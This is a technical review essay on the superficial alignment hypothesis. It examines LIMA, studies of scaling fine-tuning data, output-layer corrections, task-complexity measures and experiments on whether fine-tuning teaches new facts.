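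None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a follow-up question, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples, the set Hewitt and colleagues later used. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and needed only a little supervision to do it.

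### From few examples to the origin of an ability

The argument from these results to the hypothesis has four steps:

1. After tuning on 1,000 examples, the model answers a wide range of requests well.
2. A thousand examples are too few to teach the knowledge and skills that those answers require.
3. The knowledge and skills therefore came from pretraining, and tuning supplied the format.
4. Post-training on a larger scale adds little more, so it too mostly supplies format.

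The second step is convincing for facts. No set of 750,000 tokens could cover what 300 varied questions ask about, so the model must have learned most of those facts earlier. The step is less convincing for skills, because a well-prepared learner can pick up a new skill from a few examples. A strong chess player can learn a variant with different rules for the knight from one page of instructions, but could not play it before reading them. Similarly, a model that picks up a behaviour from 30 examples may already have had it, or may have had only the component skills needed to learn it quickly.

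For conversation, the first explanation seems more likely. LIMA handled 27 of 42 turns acceptably before it was trained on any dialogues, so adding 30 dialogues mostly made an existing behaviour more reliable. The evidence for this is the earlier success, not the small number of dialogues.

Needing many examples also doesn't show that a skill is new to the model. A model may need a million examples to learn a new skill, or to stop making occasional mistakes in one it already has. The number of examples needed to train a behaviour is only loosely related to whether the base model could already produce it.

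LIMA does not provide the evidence that the fourth step needs. Claude and GPT-4 beat LIMA by wide margins, and the experiment could not show how much of their lead came from post-training. Even if 1,000 general examples teach only format, a million examples of worked mathematics might teach something else.

One of the three claims can also be true while another is false. If all of a model's knowledge came from pretraining but the model still needed a great deal of tuning to use it well, the claim about knowledge would be true and the claim about few examples false. In the chess variant, a few examples are enough, but they teach more than a format.

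### Early criticism of the evidence

Nardo objected mainly that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. They had measured which responses people liked, but not whether the model could pass an exam, answer general-knowledge questions or write code that met a specification.

Nardo also objected to the headline result, that LIMA's responses were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, because ties account for 25 of those 43 percentage points. To remove the ties, Nardo assumed that the strength of people's preferences follows a normal distribution and that people call a tie when their preference is weak. On this assumption, LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 34% with Claude, 45% with Bard, 54% with DaVinci003 and 64% with Alpaca.

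Safety was another weak point. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The researchers reported no safety figures for the rival models on the same prompts, so LIMA's results can't be compared with theirs.

Some readers of the post defended the paper. One argued that human judgments are generally better evidence than benchmarks, because test questions can leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. The same reader considered any competition with GPT-4, then the best model available, a demanding test. Another pointed out that benchmarks such as MMLU measure capabilities, which tuning was unlikely to improve. But that is close to the hypothesis itself, which is a reason to run such benchmarks before and after tuning. Nardo conceded that the paper never defines what it means to tune a model "sufficiently", an omission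 that became important later.

Later work also cast doubt on what win rates measure. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Models tuned on these examples consistently beat models tuned on LIMA's curated set, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. Longer responses may contain more to learn from, as the researchers suggest, or the judges may be biased toward longer answers. Either way, a model can do well in these comparisons without hand-picked training data.

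### Scaling on tasks with right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the kind of test Nardo had asked for. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset had. They used only supervised tuning and updated every weight. The smaller models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and some runs used Llama models of up to 70 billion.

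The scores fitted a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, so a large $b$ means that more data helps little. The table gives the constants for Llama 3 8B. SubQA consists of questions that take two steps, such as finding who played a film role and then which government post that person held. HumanEval+ is a programming test.

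| Training data | Test | Examples available | $a$ | $b$ | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 7,500 | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35% |
| SubQA | SubQA | 2,700 | 11.54 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Conifer (instructions with constraints) | IFEval | 5,000 | 31.06 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | IFEval | 15,000 | 30.94 | 21.12 | 12% |
| StarCoder Self-Align (code) | HumanEval+ | 10,000 | 27.14 | 23.43 | 10% |

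On GSM8K, the fitted curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. The model was still improving after the first thousand examples, but by then it had reached about three quarters of its final score, and each further example added less than the one before.

The curve's direction matters more than its exact form. This curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it cannot hold indefinitely. Over the tested range, a curve that rises with the logarithm of $D$ would probably fit about as well. Memorised test questions probably do not explain the rise, because the GSM8K-trained Llama models showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of problems written to check for contamination.

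Pretraining also mattered a great deal in these experiments. The curves for different base models did not cross, so the model that was better at a task with little tuning stayed better with more. According to the fitted curves, tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples brings Llama 3 70B to about 69% on GSM8K and the 8B model to about 47%. That gap is larger than the 8B model's gain from the remaining 6,500 examples.

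### Format errors and reasoning errors

A score could still rise because the model is learning to format its answers correctly. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama 3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all available examples. The training responses split each problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn and gave the final result in a fixed form. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer separately for errors in this format and in reasoning, and in mathematics also for errors in arithmetic. One answer could have several kinds of error.

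Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. That continued fall is the best evidence in the study that tuning teaches more than format, at least if "format" means the layout of a response.

The researchers add a much weaker statistical argument. For Llama 3 8B, the total number of mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on SubQA) than with format errors (0.93 and 0.83). With only four sizes of training set, 0.98 and 0.93 are hard to tell apart. Reasoning errors are also a subset of the mistakes, so when most wrong answers contain faulty reasoning, the two counts will rise and fall together whatever the cause.

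The model made fewer reasoning errors after tuning, but the base model may already have been capable of the same reasoning. For example, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five before tuning and in three out of five afterwards will also make fewer errors. An and colleagues found that base Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model in this study, solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems with eight worked examples in its prompt, more than Llama 3 8B solved after tuning on 1,000 problems. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, but a good prompt could probably produce much of the gain from tuning.

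### A preferred model with wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues then tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples from a single task. They measured accuracy and had GPT-4o choose between the responses, using the same instructions as Zhou and colleagues.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model | Neither |
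|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, one model was right three times as often as the LIMA model, but the judge almost never preferred it. The LIMA model answered like a chatbot, while the other model wrote the terse chain of questions and answers it was trained on. This confirms Nardo's suspicion that LIMA's own evaluation could have missed large differences in ability.

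On SubQA, however, the judge mostly preferred the more accurate model, so win rates are not always misleading about accuracy. Two tasks are too few to tell when they will be. Wrong names may be easier for a judge to notice than wrong steps in a calculation, but the study did not test this.

The accuracy figures also limit what LIMA can show about the hypothesis. A thousand general examples did not bring out the mathematical ability that a thousand mathematics examples did, so a good assistant style is not enough to make all of a model's abilities available. But the thousand mathematics examples tripled the score, which fits the claim that small datasets can have large effects.

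### The versions in dispute

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute three claims to the hypothesis: that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can "saturate" performance on a task. They dispute the first claim with a separate experiment on recent news. The first and third claims are stronger than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining and that a small set of examples could tune a model "sufficiently", which is a lower standard than reaching the best possible score. They also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

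The main defence of the hypothesis, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, rests on the difference between "sufficiently" and "saturate". They agree that a few examples often leave a model short of its best score, but argue that this does not refute the hypothesis. Their version of the hypothesis is that, with access to a pretrained model, high performance on many otherwise complex tasks takes little added information, which they measure by the length of the shortest program that achieves it. The last few points of accuracy may require much more information.

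For example, they adapted the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to score 78.4% on GSM8K with about 151 kilobytes of added information, the size of a small photograph. They found no substantial improvement with much larger programs, and suggest that reaching the maximum may take considerably more information, which is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' curves.

This version also brings together three kinds of evidence that people had offered separately. Some studies, such as LIMA, adapt a model with few examples, some change only a small share of its weights, and some, such as Lin and colleagues' work with URIAL, change only the prompt. All three methods add little information to what the pretrained model already contains.

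The reply succeeds against the argument from saturation, but the restated hypothesis is harder to refute than the original. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled way to decide how little information is superficial or how high a score is high performance, so they study the trade-off between information and performance without setting a threshold. Their version also drops the claim that tuning teaches only format. A small amount of added information could still contain a new procedure, since the rules of a chess variant fit on one page.

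Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and OLMoE models, agrees that pretraining is important but rejects the conclusion that a small dataset is enough for post-training. In the "elicitation" view Lambert set out in the 2025 Interconnects article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour the base model already has, but doing this well can take a lot of work. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps for a season while making the car much faster. For example, the second version of OLMoE Instruct scored an average of 48 on a set of benchmarks, up from 35, with most of its pretraining unchanged.

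Lambert criticizes LIMA on the grounds that a few thousand examples can improve scores on chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench without a matching improvement on harder tasks, and says this is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. Lambert also accepts, based on work by Raghavendra and colleagues, that post-training can teach new skills. But it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and Lambert considers it safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. With the OpenMathInstruct 2 dataset, mathematics scores kept rising up to 14 million examples, but Lambert interprets even this result as evidence for elicitation because most of the gain came early.

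The GSM8K scaling results therefore have different consequences for each version:

| Version | Claim | Consequence of the GSM8K results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Tuning teaches format, and a small set is enough for a good assistant | Counts against the claim about format, unless "format" includes how to work through a problem |
| The version Raghavendra and colleagues reject | A few examples bring a model to its best score | False for this task |
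| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Pretraining puts high scores within easy reach, though perhaps not the highest | Compatible |
| Lambert | The base model supplies most of the potential, and extracting it can take extensive training | Compatible |

Lambert has since narrowed the elicitation view. The 2025 post treats the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for that view, while Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the two only as related. Citing the growing amount of computation that developers use for reinforcement learning, Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training, such as adapting a model to a special purpose. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model, and the share is larger for newer systems.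 Lambert may be right, but the amount of computation, like the number of examples, doesn't show whether training built a new skill or made an existing one more reliable.

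## Two attempts to measure how superficial the change is

Much of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis continues because "superficial" has no agreed scale. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a chat model's improvement they could reproduce by changing only the last layer of the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how short a program can be and still bring the base model to a given score. The first measure depends on where in the network the change happens, and the second on how much information the change contains. The two can disagree about the same model because a change deep in the network can contain very little information.

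### Correcting only the output layer

At each step, a model's layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a final vector $f(x_t)$. The output layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Chen and colleagues froze the whole base model and added a trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to its output layer:

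$$p_{\text{corr}}(\cdot \mid x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\, f_{\text{base}}(x_t)\big).$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to make the corrected model's predictions match the chat model's on the same text:

$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x_t) \,\|\, p_{\text{corr}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big).$$

Chen and colleagues chose imitation over ordinary fine-tuning because outside data might have added knowledge the chat model lacked. The frozen layers still compute the same vector from a given text, so the correction can change only how the model turns that vector into a token. They call whatever the correction can reproduce "superficial knowledge" and the rest "deep knowledge".

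The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B. The last column is the corrected model's change from the base model divided by the chat model's change. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with misconceptions, ToxiGen measures toxic output, and AdvBench measures harmful answers to malicious requests.

| Test | Base | Corrected | Chat | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
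| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correction reproduced 62% of the gain on GSM8K and 67% on TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial, especially for safety, but that reasoning requires deeper changes.

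The safety results are less impressive than they look. Neither safety test penalises refusals, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly on both. Chen and colleagues also trained the correction on about 3,100 questions from the same four benchmarks and tested it on other questions from those benchmarks. Every AdvBench question is harmful, so the correction could do well there by learning to start answers with an apology.

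The choice of training questions also affects the comparison with simpler methods. Llama-2-7B scored only 4.9% on GSM8K with the URIAL prompt and 5.8% after tuning on LIMA's examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that their correction did better because it captures more of the superficial knowledge, but it was also trained on 1,000 GSM8K questions, which the other two methods did not use.

The TruthfulQA test used only 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The data therefore cannot show whether the corrected model is really worse than the chat model on this test.

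These percentages also reflect more than instruction tuning, because Llama 2's chat models had been through repeated rounds of preference tuning (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Chen and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 are a better guide to instruction tuning alone, because its tuned version had only supervised tuning. The correction again removed all measured toxicity, and it reproduced 74% of the gain on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K it reproduced only 25% of the gain, raising accuracy from 22.4% to 27.7%, compared with 44.0% for the tuned model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the GSM8K share was 38%. The superficial share of the improvement in mathematics therefore varies a great deal between models.

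### The bakery problem

Chen and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with a GSM8K problem. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen, for a total of \$694.

The base model ignored the quantities. It started with a heading, added the three prices and answered \$203. The chat model started with "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by its quantity and added the results correctly. The corrected model used the same opening and the same method:

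| | Donuts | Cupcakes | Cheesecakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68 | 80 | 55 | 203 |
| Corrected model | 3 × 68 = 204 | 2 × 80 = 160 | 6 × 55 = 330 | 894 |
| Chat model | 3 × 68 = 204 | 2 × 80 = 160 | 6 × 55 = 330 | 694 |

All three multiplications are right, but 204, 160 and 330 add up to 694, not 894. Chen and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's solution, stopping just before the first digit of the total. The base model's most likely next token was "8", while the chat model's was "6". They argue that to add the numbers, the model must combine information from several places in the text, and that a change to the output layer cannot give it this ability.

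The argument is plausible, but one wrong digit is weak evidence for it. The base model may have ranked "6" a close second, and would then get the sum right in some random samples. In another example, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. The corrected model wrote out its steps but left out "three times a week" and answered 180 metres, as the base model had. In a third example, about an alarm clock, the corrected model reached the correct total, as the chat model had.

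The bakery problem also shows why it is misleading to call everything the correction can do "superficial". The corrected model used a better method and multiplied by the quantities, rather than just presenting the base model's answer more neatly. The correction changed only the choice of tokens, but each generated token becomes part of the text that the frozen layers read at the next step, so the new tokens led the base model into a different calculation. After "The cost of 3 dozen donuts =", the frozen layers could already work out the product.

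Another experiment supports the idea that the correction brings out abilities in the base model. Chen and colleagues built a version of the correction that takes the base model's highest token scores as input instead of its final vector, so it can be attached to any model with the same vocabulary. They trained it using the 7-billion-parameter chat model. It raised the GSM8K score of the 7-billion-parameter base model from 3.7% to 11.1% and that of the 13-billion-parameter base model from 6.6% to 16.8%. Both models received the same correction, so the larger model's bigger gain must come from what it could already do.

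### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from a definition of a task. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs $x$, a probability distribution over them, and a function $S$ that scores each answer. The score of a program $P$ is its expected result:

$$\mathrm{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S(x, P(x))\big].$$

For GSM8K, $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the score is the program's accuracy. The *task complexity* at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches it:

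$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to those weights. The weights do not count towards its length.

A program that solves 90% of GSM8K problems without a model must contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a good model, it may need only a short prompt. The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the amount of information the model holds about the task at that score. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ but a low $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$.

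Task complexity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For task complexity, the program must handle many inputs and is allowed some errors. No general procedure can compute either quantity, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs and measured their lengths. If a program of 5,000 bits reaches the target, the task complexity is at most 5,000 bits.

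### How data, adapters and prompts become programs

Each program consists of a Python script and a data file. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count both, but not Python's libraries. They built three kinds of program, which differ in what the file contains.

*Training data.* The program stores examples, compressed using the model itself, and fine-tunes the model on them. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so predictable text takes little space. This length is the token's training loss in bits, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the stored text. The program decodes one batch with the current model, trains on it and then decodes the next batch with the updated model.

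*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of coding with two people who start with identical models and the same list of questions. One also has the answers and sends them in order, using the current model to encode each one. Both then make the same training update. The receiver ends up with an exact copy of the trained model, although the sender never transmitted its weights.

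*Adapters.* The program stores a set of trained numbers and adds them to the model. LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest such pair has 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take about 131,000 bits, compared with 268 million for the whole matrix.

*Prompts.* The program stores a compressed prompt, decodes it with the model and places it before each question. The model's weights don't change. The prompts contain either examples alone or examples with an explanation of the task, as in URIAL.

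Because all three kinds of program have a length in bits, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could compare them. They plotted score against length and kept each program unless another was both shorter and higher-scoring. Prompts generally scored best at the shortest lengths and training data at medium lengths, and the longest programs were adapters.

### Results for pretrained models

The main experiments tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on GSM8K, IFEval and English-to-French translation. They used checkpoints from the end of each model's first pretraining stage, before the mid-training in which Olmo 3's developers added instruction data.

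Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The scripts alone took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so at least 2,080 of those 4,358 bits must be ordinary code for running the model, which leaves fewer than 300 bytes for information about how to answer the questions. For translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

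Further gains took much more information. The 151-kilobyte program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K scored 6 points higher than the 4,358-bit program but was about 275 times as long. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

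Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore say that reaching a pretrained model's best score takes megabytes to gigabytes. The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. SmolLM3's roughly 3 billion weights fill about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a program of that size in effect stores a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A shorter program could store the training data and repeat the fine-tuning. The researchers put the GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. If the training run can be repeated exactly, the shorter program would reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

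### What the lengths leave out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that their program lengths are upper bounds and that nobody knows how much shorter the shortest programs are. The gigabyte figure illustrates this limitation.

The bound can depend heavily on the training method used to find the adapter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. With reinforcement learning, an adapter of 13 numbers, or 208 bits, raised the score from 76% to 91%. Supervised tuning reached only 83% with an adapter of the same size, and worked best with at least a million numbers. Someone who tried only supervised tuning would therefore have greatly overestimated the length needed for 91%.

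This model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result does not show how little information a base model needs. In another evaluation that Morris and colleagues quote, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this additional training, which suggests that part of the gain from 76% came from answering in the expected format. But training 13 numbers on harder mathematics problems also raised the average on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%.

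Finding a short program can also take a lot of computation. Each GSM8K training run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts in total. Morris and colleagues repeated such runs with different learning rates and random seeds. Task complexity counts only the final 13 numbers, so it does not measure how much training someone would need to bring out the behaviour.

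The length of stored training data has a different problem, because it includes details that do not help with the task. To store a worked solution, a program has to encode its exact wording, even if many other wordings would have taught the same method. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that subtracts what remains unpredictable after training:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

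Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the $i$-th answer just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits the final model needs to encode a new answer. If 1,000 answers take 2,000 bits during training and the final model needs 1.5 bits for each new answer, the *excess description length* is 500 bits. For random answers it is about zero, although storing them could take a lot of space. Donoway and colleagues also recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, so that the bits used to learn the format aren't mixed with those used to learn the task.

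The measure has no threshold for "superficial", and it depends on the choice of programming language when programs are very short. Switching languages provably changes task complexity by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount could be thousands of bits, which is negligible for a program of several megabytes but large relative to one of 4,358 bits.

The experiments do not test the half of the hypothesis about how complex a task is without a pretrained model. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that solves 72% of GSM8K problems without one, so $C(T_\delta)$ is unknown, though it is reasonable to assume that it is high.

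### Program length after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the GSM8K and IFEval experiments with randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. With Olmo 3 7B, their best GSM8K score was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The IFEval score from random weights is fairly high, probably because some instructions, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy by accident.

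The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved the scores. The researchers describe this as a collapse in complexity and take it as a precise account of how post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

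Task complexity does collapse in the data, but we can't tell from this where the ability came from. The measure lets a program use the model's weights without counting them towards the program's length, so anything post-training adds to the weights isn't counted either. Suppose a developer trains a model on GSM8K problems until it solves 80% of them. A program that reaches 80% with that model needs almost no extra information, whether the training taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had.

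The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues note could partly explain the collapse. To separate the two effects, they also ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. However, the reductions they quote in bits come from GSM8K and IFEval.

The comparison also covers all of post-training, which for Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens, and not just instruction tuning.

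The pretrained results are more informative about where the ability came from. A program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, could bring the pretrained Olmo 3 7B to 67.6% on GSM8K, so reaching that score required far less than the 180 gigabytes of data used in post-training. The SmolLM3 results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. No program that the researchers tried brought its pretrained version above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the best score with its post-trained version was 82.8%. A better program might close that gap.

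### Why the two measures can disagree

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the output-layer method on Olmo 3 7B. On GSM8K, training only the output layer gave a long program with low accuracy, while other methods scored higher with far fewer bits. An output layer is large because it has a row for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens and a final vector of 4,096 numbers, Chen and colleagues' correction has about 131 million numbers, which take about 262 megabytes when stored directly at 16 bits each.

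Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the definition, because they see no reason why only changes that a linear output layer can make should count as superficial. The objection is right if "superficial" means that a change takes little information. But Chen and colleagues wanted to isolate what a model can gain without any change to how its layers process a given text. The length of a program does not measure that, since even a brief prompt changes what every layer computes.

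In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) varied depth while keeping length the same. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to the activations at one layer. Each vector had 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests with random sampling.

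| What they trained | Average accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 0% |
| One vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 51% |
| One vector at a middle layer | 40.0% | 87% |
| The whole model | 43.8% | 100% |

The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To", as the corrected model did in the bakery problem. Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain without any training. The middle-layer vector is the same length, but it closed much more of the gap because the later layers could process its effects. The two vectors are therefore equally superficial if we measure by program length, but much of the middle-layer vector's gain is deep if we count as superficial only what an output-layer change can reproduce.

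Part of the gain in both cases probably came from making random sampling less harmful, since the untrained model scored 24.8% when it always picked the most probable token. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so it shows that depth and length can differ, but not how they differ in instruction tuning.

A change can also be superficial by Chen and colleagues' measure but require a long program. Suppose tuning teaches a model to give every one-token answer in a secret code that replaces each of 32,000 tokens with another. Rearranging the rows of the output layer is enough to produce this change, so it is entirely superficial by their measure. But if the code is random, a program has to store the whole substitution table, which takes about 430,000 bits, roughly 100 times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K.

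The measures also use different standards of success. Chen and colleagues compare the corrected model with one particular chat model. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's chat model fails 77% of the problems, so the correction achieves 53% of the chat model's gain even though the corrected model still fails 86%. Task complexity uses a fixed target score, so it doesn't depend on the quality of a company's chat model.

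## Whether fine-tuning adds factual knowledge

To test the superficial alignment hypothesis on facts, researchers first need to know which facts a base model already has. They can then fine-tune it on facts it lacks and measure how well it learns them and how this affects the rest of its knowledge.

### What counts as knowing a fact

A single answer is weak evidence of what a base model knows, because it depends on the prompt and on random sampling. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore collected 170 answers to each question. The questions had short answers and came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question they used ten prompts, each with four random examples of the same kind of question, and took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They then used these answers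 to sort the facts into four grades. The shares in the table are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google.

| Grade | Most probable answers | Random samples | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | – | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | – | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
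| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The program accepted only exact matches. Of 100 answers it had marked wrong, 10 either paraphrased the right answer or differed from it only in how specific they were, so the model probably knew a few of the "unknown" facts. The grade is still a good predictor, since after fine-tuning on other questions, the model never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

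A model can store a fact that it almost never outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the activations of three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the model did not generate the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one the model had generated. Some of these rankings may be luck, since the correct answer can easily come first when there are few wrong answers to compare it with.

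Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test storage and recall separately. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. A change in recall alone can therefore change a model's score on factual questions.

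### Teaching a model facts it does not know

In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions and answers about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. They varied the share of facts the model didn't already know and kept the size of the training set fixed. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

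The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones now reduced test accuracy. When they made up half of the training set, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%.

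A simple formula fitted the results from all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the predicted drop from learning all of that half is $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4 points, which matches the measured drop. A similar formula, with a smaller drop of $3.0\,u$, fitted seven kinds of fact absent from the training data. So learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model slightly worse at naming the founders of organisations.

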